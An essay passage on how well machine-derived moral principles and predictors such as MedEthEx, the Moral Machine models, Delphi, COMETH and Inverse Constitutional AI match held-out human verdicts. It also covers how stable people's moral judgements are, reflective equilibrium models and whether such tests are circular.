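Simplicity can also be useful if there are no moral truths. An anti-realist can try to predict what people will conclude about a case after reflection, since that is a fact about those people. The verdicts she works from will contain slips caused by tiredness, haste or the wording of a case, and a simpler theory may predict later verdicts better because it does not fit those slips. She can also use the theory to correct a verdict if she expects the person would withdraw it after thinking longer. But this gives her no reason to reject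 a verdict that people would still hold after as much reflection as they could manage, and those are the verdicts people would have to give up to accept the most radical theories.

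## How have machine-made moral principles done on cases they were not built from?

For about twenty years, researchers have trained machines on moral judgements about some cases and tested them on others. Some produce principles that people can read, while others are opaque predictors that give only a verdict on each case. Many have scored well on the new cases, but how much a good score means depends on who decided which answers were correct and how closely the new cases resembled the training cases.

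### Four cases to learn from, fourteen to check

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that learned a principle for one medical dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program works from its user's ratings, not from a description of the case. The user rates how far each option would satisfy or violate three duties: to prevent harm, to improve the patient's quality of life and to respect the patient's autonomy.

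Accepting the refusal may cause no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may miss out on no improvement in quality of life, some improvement or a lot. The refusal may be fully autonomous or less than fully autonomous, for example because the patient believes a false rumour. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the program learned from four of them. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker should accept this. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have the disease. Here the worker should try again.

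From these cases, the program derived the principle that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal. The principle also gives the answers that Anderson and colleagues consider correct in the other fourteen cases.

Twelve of those fourteen cases were easy. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Four more follow from the other training cases in the same way. The program had to go beyond what it had learned in only two cases. Both are in the first column of the table, which shows the principle's verdicts on refusals that are less than fully autonomous.

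| Harm from accepting | No improvement lost | Some improvement lost | Large improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept (training case) | try again (training case) |
| Some | try again | try again (training case) | try again |
| Severe | try again | try again | try again |

A rival principle fits the four training cases equally well. It scores the harm and the lost improvement from 0 to 2 each, and the worker should try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and the total is at least 2. This rule agrees with the program's principle in thirteen of the fourteen remaining cases. They differ only when accepting the refusal would cause some harm but lose no improvement, where, under the rival principle, the worker should accept it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the cases would also cover all of them.

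The choice between these two principles therefore depends on one verdict. The correct answers came from the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to the paper, reflect a general consensus. A verdict from someone helping to build the system is weak evidence when the choice depends on it alone. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which describes a later medical project, says better answers are hard to find because ethical problems rarely have an objectively correct solution to look up, whereas a pathologist can label a tissue sample as healthy or abnormal. It suggests cases that went before clinical ethics committees as a source.

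### Finding out what a theory has missed

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected about forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used about fifteen million of them, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained several models on 80 per cent of these decisions and tested them on the other 20 per cent, repeating this with five different splits. A prediction was correct if it matched the participant's choice.

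| Model | What it takes into account | Correct on held-out decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | whether the car must swerve, and who is crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | a value for each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | both of the above | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of revision | further rules, such as saving humans before animals | 76.8% |
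| Neural network | the same facts as the first hybrid, with no stated principles | 76.8% |

No model could have predicted close to 100 per cent of the decisions, because participants disagreed with each other. Even someone who knew how participants had split on every dilemma would have predicted only 80.4 per cent.

The neural network predicted better than the first hybrid, so the hybrid was missing something. Many of the hybrid's worst errors turned out to be noise, which made them an unreliable guide to what it was missing. In the worst error, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, at most 25.5 per cent chose to kill the humans. A theorist who added a clause to explain the odd result would have overfitted her theory.

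Agrawal and colleagues instead looked for dilemmas on which the hybrid disagreed with the neural network, which had learned from enough similar dilemmas to smooth out such oddities. The biggest disagreements involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The hybrid penalized the human's side once for crossing illegally and again because the car would have to swerve to spare the human. Together these penalties outweighed the human's higher value, so the hybrid predicted that people would sacrifice the human, but most didn't. The researchers added a rule for saving humans before animals, and rules about age and other differences. After three more rounds of revision, the hybrid predicted as well as the network, though by then it included rules for combinations of up to three factors.

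The researchers stopped revising when the two models' scores were closest, so the held-out decisions had some influence on the final version. For a cleaner test, they ran three experiments with new participants and registered their predictions in advance. The revised model needed an exception for criminals, which suggested that people would save a criminal from the car less often than another person when the alternative was to hit a dog. They did so in all eighteen comparisons, by 11 to 28 percentage points. Across the three experiments, 36 of 38 comparisons came out as predicted. Twelve of the 38 predictions were only that there would be no significant difference, which is easier to get right.

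The model made these successful predictions partly by giving less weight to the lives of criminals, which few people would defend as a moral principle. Whether predicting people's judgements amounts to predicting morality is a separate question. But the experiments do show that principles refined on one set of judgements can predict the judgements of people who did not contribute to that set.

AIC would not have helped in choosing between the models. It adds a penalty of about 6,000 points for the network's roughly three thousand parameters, but with twelve million training decisions, raising the average log likelihood per decision by only 0.001 subtracts about 24,000. AIC favoured the network over the first hybrid, which had 22 parameters. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that on very large datasets, formulas like AIC measure little more than fit.

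### A predictor for everyday judgements

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested an opaque predictor on a much wider range of situations. The team trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements about everyday life, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of 1,000 held-out examples. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 79.5 per cent.

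Three crowdworkers assessed each of Delphi's answers, and the majority decided whether it was correct. The workers saw the answer and judged whether it was plausible, which is a lower standard than matching a verdict they had given beforehand. Many of the examples must also have been easy, because Delphi scored 86.9 per cent on an automatic measure after training on only a thousandth of the data, compared with 93.2 per cent after training on all of it.

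The researchers then wrote 259 situations to test whether Delphi could handle added context. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. When extra context moved the participants' judgements in one direction, Delphi's predictions always moved the same way. Agreement was 74.5 per cent when the size of the change also had to match. These results are better evidence than the 92.8 per cent, because a system that had only learned that killing is bad would have failed this test.

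### Principles that people can read

Delphi gives no reasons, so nobody could learn a moral theory from its answers alone. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system designed to show which features of a situation affect its verdicts. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for one's own benefit, and 101 participants responded with "blame", "neutral" or "support".

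For each kind of act, COMETH groups scenarios that drew a similar mix of responses. A language model then lists features that the scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack, such as the patient's explicit consent to euthanasia. COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group. It then predicts that group's most common response.

COMETH predicted the majority response in about 60 per cent of scenarios, while language models that answered directly managed about 30 per cent. This comparison makes COMETH look better than it should. Random guessing among the three responses would be right 33 per cent of the time, and one of the language models often failed to give any of the three. COMETH had also learned from the participants' verdicts, which the other models were not given.

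The standard of correctness was also fairly rough. Each participant saw only fifty scenarios, so about seventeen people judged each one. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Ten of the seventeen supported the farmer, four were neutral and three blamed him. With so few judges, another sample could easily have produced a different majority in the closer cases.

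Morlat and colleagues tested COMETH on two scenarios at a time after fitting the weights to the rest. Earlier steps had used the participants' responses to sort the scenarios into groups and choose the features, and they do not describe repeating those steps for each test. If the groups already included the test scenarios, some information about the right answers leaked into the system, making the test partly circular.

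Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested a much simpler set of principles. They asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each participant considered twelve, first ticking which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rating how acceptable each was from 1 to 7.

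The researchers fitted a weight for each quality to 99 of the cases, predicted the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this until they had predicted all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in the ratings, where 100 would be perfect and 0 no better than always guessing the overall average. When the researchers used only risk and benefit, the figure fell to 69.6 per cent. People's verdicts on these cases therefore depend on more than risk and benefit.

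However, the five qualities are matters of judgment, unlike the number of people on a track. Predicting the verdict on a new case requires asking people whether it is dishonest or unnatural, and here the same participants answered that question and then gave the verdict. Someone who dislikes an application may call it dishonest for that reason. To correct for this, the researchers measured each quality separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, and averaged the two. The qualities then accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variation. That is still substantial, but about half of the original success may have come from people matching their descriptions to their verdicts.

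### Who applies the principles?

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a machine that reads judgements and returns a short list of principles. Its data were mostly people's preferences between two chatbot replies, which are seldom moral verdicts, but the method could be used on verdicts. For each pair of replies, a language model suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges principles that are nearly identical, tests the resulting list on all the training pairs, and discards any that predict the choices poorly or rarely apply. A language model then uses the final list, called a constitution, to choose between replies in new pairs.

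In the main experiment, the program learned from 65 pairs and the researchers tested the constitution on 65 others, counting the majority choice of four annotators as correct. GPT-4o did about as well with the constitution as without it. It already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so this result could not show whether the principles had any effect.

The researchers therefore reversed every preference in the data and ran the program again. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed preferences 27 per cent of the time without a constitution and 66 per cent with one, so the written principles must have contained information about those preferences. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

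The same problem would arise in testing a moral theory proposed by an AI. Someone has to apply the theory's principles to get predictions from them, and if a language model does this, its correct verdicts may come from what it had already learned about human morality. The model's developers would need to compare its verdicts with and without the theory, and would learn most from cases it gets wrong without the theory.

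### New cases and new kinds of case

A held-out case can be new to a system and still closely resemble the cases it was trained on. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's and found a correlation of .95, where 1 is the highest possible. The scenarios came from published psychology studies, so GPT-3.5's training data might have included them or very similar text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues investigated whether similarity to the training data explained the correlation.

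Schröder and colleagues took thirty of the scenarios and reworded each slightly to change its meaning a lot. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on about ten million responses from psychology experiments.

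The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original scenarios, but at .46 to .64 on the reworded ones. People's average rating for campaigning to release prisoners was 2.6 when the prisoners were wrongfully convicted and −1.4 when they were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o mini's ratings were 3.9 and 3.8. Centaur's extra training did not help. Its correlation with people on the reworded scenarios was .61, compared with .64 for the model it was based on.

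The original correlations were also less impressive than they look, because all thirty actions were clearly good or clearly bad. No average human rating fell between −1.9 and 2.3. A predictor that gave every good action one rating and every bad action a lower one would have reached a correlation of about .99. Rewording moved many of the human ratings towards the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to achieve. The drop in correlation therefore overstates how much worse the models became, but they clearly failed on the prisoner campaign, since their rating of it barely changed.

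All four models are now old, and newer ones may well detect a changed word. The method is still useful for testing whether a system responds to the features that matter morally or only to familiar wording.

Delphi had similar trouble when the public chose the questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to an early online version got the answer that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. They also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. So a predictor can have a low error rate on a random sample of everyday situations and still make terrible mistakes on questions that are rare in that sample.

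Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this by combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on them from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary held-out examples. The rules were therefore most useful on the cases least like the training data, although the system still depended on Delphi for many of its verdicts.

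The study of attitudes to AI allows another test of this kind, because Eriksson and colleagues published separate weights for forty personal uses of AI, forty organizational uses, and twenty ways of treating AI systems themselves. The twenty treatments did not influence the other two sets of weights. When used to predict the ratings of the treatments, the organizational weights account for about 85 per cent of the variation and the personal weights for only about half. The table gives four examples, on a scale where 4 is neutral.

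| Treatment of an AI | Participants' average | Predicted from organizational uses | Predicted from personal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an assistant | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Deleting a companion that asks not to be "killed" | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Giving a system false data to bias its results | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

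Both sets of weights accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in their own forty cases. Nobody could have predicted from those figures that one set would do much better than the other on a new kind of case. The personal weights even rated deleting the companion on the wrong side of neutral.

### Do different principles predict equally well?

Findeis and colleagues warn that a constitution that performs well is rarely the only one that would. They see this as an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data equally well. They also point out that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. In three of six runs on the original preferences, the constitution included a principle favouring wordy or redundant replies. The annotators probably weren't following such a rule, but they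 may have preferred replies that happened to be long.

The Moral Machine models show the same thing on a much larger scale. The second and third rounds of revision produced different sets of rules, but both correctly predicted 76.4 per cent of held-out decisions. More data of the same kind would have done little to separate them by accuracy, because they either gave the same prediction for most dilemmas or made the same number of mistakes on different dilemmas.

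This underdetermination is transient, since new cases could still break the tie. But a random sample of held-out cases is a poor way to find them. In the medical example, only one of fourteen cases separated the program's principle from its rival, so a random sample of five would have missed it almost two times in three. After a theory passes a test on random cases, its developers should construct the strongest rivals they can and look for cases where those rivals disagree with it. Thomson used her loop case to test the rule against using people in this way.

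### How much better is an opaque predictor?

In these studies, opaque predictors did only slightly better than stated theories when people worked hard on the theory, even though an opaque predictor can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. The neural network scored 1.2 points higher than the first hybrid, and the revised hybrid matched the network. Adding Gert's rules lowered Delphi's score on ordinary cases by 2 points.

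With little data, a readable system may do better than an opaque one. In a separate trial on fifty scenarios about stealing, COMETH assigned 82 per cent to the right group, while a random forest, a standard opaque method that combines many decision trees, got 40 per cent right. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network also did worse than the simple models until it had enough decisions to learn from. Findeis and colleagues found that their constitutions did better than a specially trained opaque model when examples were scarce, but they expect that an opaque model with far more data could outperform them.

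The gap can also help in judging a theory that an AI proposes. The AI's developers could train an opaque predictor on the same verdicts and test both on the same held-out cases. If the theory matches 80 per cent of the new verdicts and the predictor 81 per cent, the theory has captured nearly all of the pattern that the predictor could find, and most of its failures are probably due to noise or disagreement among the judges. If the predictor instead matches 95 per cent, the theory has missed a pattern in the verdicts, and the developers could look for it in the cases where the two disagree.

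## Are considered verdicts stable enough to test a theory against?

A theory's failure to match a held-out verdict counts for little if the person who gave the verdict might have answered differently a week earlier or after reading the cases in another order, or if an equally careful colleague might disagree. Psychologists have measured all three kinds of variation, mostly with the trolley problem and similar cases.

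### The same person a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). They answered again six to eight days later, and 241 of them answered a third time after another week. The table shows how many moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

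| What the agent would do to the one person | Changed sides, first to second week | Changed sides, second to third week |
|---|---|---|
| Direct poison gas into their room | 20% | 16% |
| Draw a shark towards them | 16% | 17% |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 16% | 15% |
| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 12% | 10% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 8% | 6% |

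Overall, 14 per cent of answers changed sides in the first week, by an average of 3.6 points. Another 11 per cent moved to or from the midpoint. More than half the participants changed sides at least once, usually on only one or two dilemmas, so a few careless people were not responsible for most of the changes. The surgeon's case was the most stable and the gas case the least. The gas case closely resembles the bystander's switch, on which Thomson reversed her own verdict after more than twenty years.

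These were quick answers to an online survey that paid a dollar a round, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the changes may be measurement error. People who took more care might give more stable answers. The instability doesn't seem limited to strange dilemmas, though. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared judgements about dilemmas with answers to two general questionnaires about morality and found them similarly stable.

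In the more recent *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, a kind of decision that hospitals really face. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged sixty pairs in each session, and six of these came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's most common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. People were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less steady when the features were evenly split.

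### What a perfect theory would score

Suppose a judge has a settled view about every case but sometimes gives the opposite answer by mistake, with the same chance *e* each time. Her answers on two occasions match if both are correct or both are mistakes. If she repeats herself 80 per cent of the time, then

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8

and *e* is about 0.11. A theory that captured her settled view perfectly would therefore match only about 89 per cent of her single answers, or 44 out of 50. The imaginary theory that matched 45 of 50 held-out verdicts could hardly have done better with a judge like this. Asking her several times helps. If she answers each case three times and we take the more common answer, the perfect theory should match about 96 per cent.

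A judge might also repeat her answers 80 per cent of the time because she is completely steady on 60 per cent of cases and has no view on the rest, which she answers as if by tossing a coin. No theory could then be expected to match more than 80 per cent of her answers. Asking her again would not raise that figure, because she has no settled view on the remaining cases for further answers to reveal.

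Real judges are probably somewhere in between, since they change their verdicts mostly on the harder cases. Testers often need those cases most, because rival theories tend to agree about the easy ones. A tester should therefore measure how often judges give the same verdict again on each case, and compare the theory's score with the best score possible given that consistency.

Keswani and colleagues found that people with less stable judgments are harder to predict. They trained a small neural network on each participant's choices and tested it on held-back choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The least stable people also took more features into account, which would make anyone harder to model, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

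### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups. For a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant judged the bystander's switch and one other case, either pushing a man off the footbridge or dropping him through the trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

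Participants rated turning the trolley 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the other two cases moved less. Order affected philosophers no less than other academics, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that specializing in ethics, already knowing the trolley problem or having had a stable opinion about it reduced the effect.

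An effect of this size could decide a test between moral rules. The rule against using a person as a means forbids the trapdoor and permits the switch, so its defenders would expect people to rate the trapdoor worse. When participants saw the switch first, 54 per cent rated the trapdoor worse, and most of the others rated the two cases the same. The figure fell to 30 per cent when they saw the trapdoor first. A researcher who went by the majority would have counted the first result for the rule and the second against it.

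Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and the authorities must choose between a programme that is certain to save 200 and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. The gamble was chosen by 32 per cent of the philosophers when the options described how many people would "be saved", and by 79 per cent when they described how many would "die". The answer therefore depended on the wording for at least 47 in every 100 philosophers.

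Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five such effects. The philosophers were clearly susceptible only to the contrast between saving and dying. Laypeople were also influenced by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed. This is weak evidence of expertise, because the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects.

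Most of these experiments compared different groups of people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider this a poor way to measure how unreliable individual judgements are. The average rating for the switch case could rise by one point because everyone's rating rose by one point, or because a fifth of the participants' ratings rose by five while the rest stayed the same.

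Some of the order effect may also be reasonable. Someone who has just condemned the trapdoor may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly for consistency. But people who see the switch first end up with the same information, so they should reach the same verdicts if they can revise their first answer. A tester could therefore show judges all the related cases before asking for final verdicts, which is also closer to what Rawls had in mind than a series of isolated answers.

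### Does more reflection help?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their verdicts, since only 39 per cent rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

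A minute and a half is very little time to reflect by the standards of moral philosophy. The experiment shows that a brief instruction to think harder doesn't remove order effects. It doesn't show whether a month of reading and discussion would.

People in the week-by-week study had more time, and nearly half said they had thought about at least one of the dilemmas or discussed it outside the study. But such thought and discussion seem to explain only a small share of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but the odds of changing sides between the second and third weeks were about five times as high for people who had already changed sides on the same kind of question. Only 16 per cent of participants reported changing their mind about a dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it, and they accounted for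 about a fifth of the changes. Such reports can be unreliable, so the true share could be higher or lower.

People sometimes change their moral verdicts in response to reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some participants gave up a moral belief after reading a strong argument against it, or revised a verdict after realizing that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. Anyone testing a theory against verdicts should treat such changes differently from slips. Averaging a judge's answers brings us closer to her view if they vary because she was tired, but if she changed her answer because she noticed something she had missed, the later answer is better and averaging would mix it with a view she has given up.

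Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about most. A tester can't tell which from the choices alone, and would have to ask judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Where reflective equilibrium ends

Even someone who never slips and reflects for as long as she likes might have more than one place to end up. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model of reflective equilibrium that makes this easy to see. A person in the model has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Three things make her position better:

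- account: the theory implies her commitments and little else
- systematicity: a few principles imply a lot
- faithfulness: she has kept the commitments she started with

The model scores each from the structure of her beliefs and adds them up:

Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The weights α add up to 1, and in the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest total with her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The total never falls, and the process always stops.

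One example has seven abstract sentences. We can read two of them as rival principles, A and B, and each of the other five as a verdict that the act in a particular case is permitted. The person at first accepts all five verdicts.

| Case | Starting verdict | Principle A | Principle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | permitted | silent |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
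| 4 | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| 5 | permitted | silent | permitted |

No theory can contain both principles, because they contradict each other about cases 2 and 4. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the person first adopts principle B and adds her verdict on case 1 as a second principle. She then reverses her verdict on case 2 to agree with B, drops the extra principle because the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of fit, and finally stops having a view on case 1. But at the first step she could just as well have adopted principle A together with her verdict on case 5. She would then have ended up permitting the act in case 2 and forbidding the one in case 4. The two end points have equal scores, and the model's choice between the paths is random.

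If an AI proposed principle A and its developers tested it on case 2, the result would depend on which path the judge happened to take. The developers could avoid this by using only verdicts that are the same at both end points, but the only such verdict is on case 3, where both principles agree, so it can't help them choose between the principles.

If the person instead starts out forbidding the act in case 4, the tie disappears and she always ends with principle A. A real person would also be surer of some verdicts than of others, which could break the tie, but this version of the model treats all commitments as equally firm. So the example shows only that reflective equilibrium can have more than one end point, not how often real people face such a tie.

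Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95 per cent of the runs reached the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, 88 per cent did. The model calculates the highest score separately for each starting point, so two people can both reach it and accept opposite principles, which means these figures don't measure how many people would agree. In later simulations with this model, people with different starting points did not always reach the same views, although the process brought their views closer together.

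*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) separately models a whole community. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but getting the community to settle on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult. Both models greatly simplify moral thinking. Still, they make it risky to assume that every case has one considered verdict that everybody would reach. The question of what people would conclude on reflection may have no answer until someone specifies which people, where they start and how they weigh simplicity against the verdicts they already hold.

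### Verdicts that only some people share

If careful judges continue to disagree, a theorist has to decide whose verdicts her theory should fit. If she uses only her own, it is hard to see why people who don't share her intuitions should accept the theory because it matches them. Similarly, a chemist can't support a theory with a measurement that nobody else obtains.

Testing a theory against the majority's verdict is simple, but majorities change. Within a generation, majorities in several countries went from condemning same-sex marriage to accepting it, and it would be odd if the best moral theory had changed with them. A narrow majority can also depend on who took part, as it could in the COMETH study, where about seventeen people judged each scenario.

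A stricter rule is to count only the intuitions that almost everyone shares once they understand the case. This gives stable evidence, but not much of it. Nearly everyone agrees that killing is sometimes wrong and that people should sometimes keep their promises, but every serious moral theory implies this too. Most cases that separate theories, including the footbridge case, also divide people, so this rule excludes them. A machine's theory and its rivals could therefore all pass easily.

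A tester could relax the rule by setting aside dissenters who misunderstood the case or have a personal stake in it. She would need to identify them without looking at their verdicts, because otherwise she could create agreement by removing everyone who disagreed. It seems best to keep the contested cases and report them separately, so readers can see how much of a theory's success depends on them.

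### Scoring against the whole spread of answers

A tester could use a theory to predict how the judges will divide on each case, instead of choosing one correct answer. Suppose 60 of 100 judges permit an act. A forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance that any one judge would permit it has an average squared error of 0.24, while one who gave 95 per cent has an error of 0.36. Scoring by majority would count both forecasts as correct and would treat a 60–40 division the same as a unanimous verdict.

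A moral theory implies that an act is permitted, not that 60 per cent of people will think so. Deriving a percentage from it requires assumptions about how often people make mistakes and in which kinds of case. If the forecast then fails, a defender can blame those assumptions and keep the theory, which is Duhem's problem again.

A 60–40 split among 100 judges can have different causes. All 100 may be unsure and permit the act 60 per cent of the time, or 60 may always permit it and 40 always forbid it. Asking everyone again would show which is true, since we would expect only 52 per cent to repeat their answer in the first case, but all of them in the second. In the second case, a theory that forbids the act is right about the settled view of 40 judges and wrong about that of the other 60. Its developers could then report which group's verdicts it predicts, instead of giving an average that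 describes neither group.

### Would AI judges be steadier?

Some researchers propose using AI models as judges because the models are cheap and can answer the same question thousands of times. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, with and without extra reasoning before the answer, and took the majority of three answers each time. Reasoning reversed the verdict on 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. It changed the ethical framework the model named as its basis more often, on 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

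Madur used light reasoning settings, so this doesn't show how the verdicts would hold up under long reflection. Claude averaged only 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Some of the reversals were probably noise, since models sometimes gave different verdicts when asked the same question three times in the same mode.

The models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though the increase could be due to chance. Even a reliable increase would be hard to interpret, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and so can consistently give the same mistaken verdict.

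## Is the test circular?

A held-out test takes a theory that an AI derived from some of people's verdicts and checks it against others, so the theory may seem bound to succeed.

### Rawls's precautions

John Rawls worried about this kind of circularity in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he looked for principles that would reproduce the considered verdicts of competent judges. He defined competence by traits that help people find things out or weigh other people's interests. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. If Rawls had instead defined a competent judge as someone who accepts the right principles, her verdicts would have been certain to support those principles.

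Rawls also restricted which of her verdicts count. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out trolley problems, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. To avoid circularity, he excluded verdicts that a judge reaches by deliberately applying ethical principles, although she may use a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises". He wrote that "we cannot test a principle honestly" against verdicts that someone used the principle to reach.

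He gave four reasons for accepting a set of principles:

- Anyone who deliberately applied them would reach the same verdicts that many competent judges reached without them, on a wide variety of cases.
- Competent judges come to accept them after open discussion.
- They resolve current disagreements, and difficult new cases, in ways that nearly all competent judges find acceptable after discussion.
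- When they conflict with some considered verdicts, the judges decide on reflection that those verdicts were mistaken.

Rawls compared success on new cases to a scientific theory's ability to foresee unknown facts. The comparison is loose, because his judges may learn what the principle implies before they decide whether that is acceptable. Lecoq de Boisbaudran also knew Mendeleev's predicted density for gallium when he remeasured it, but the metal could still have turned out less dense than predicted. A judge who knows what the principle implies has no comparable measurement to keep her judgment accurate.

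Rawls also gave principles credit for changing people's minds. That may be a merit, but if someone changed her verdict because of a principle, the new verdict can't also count as a successful prediction of that principle.

Someone who calls the held-out test circular could mean any of five things:

- The judges already held the theory.
- The testers chose judges who agreed with it.
- The judges revised their verdicts to fit it.
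- The AI had read the answers in its training text.
- The AI's arguments persuaded the judges.

### Judges who already hold the theory

Suppose 20 of 100 judges are utilitarians who answer every case by applying the theory, and the other 80 split evenly on the hard cases. The majority then gives the utilitarian answer to every hard case, by 60 to 40. Utilitarianism correctly predicts all of these majority answers, but only because 20 judges used it to reach their own answers.

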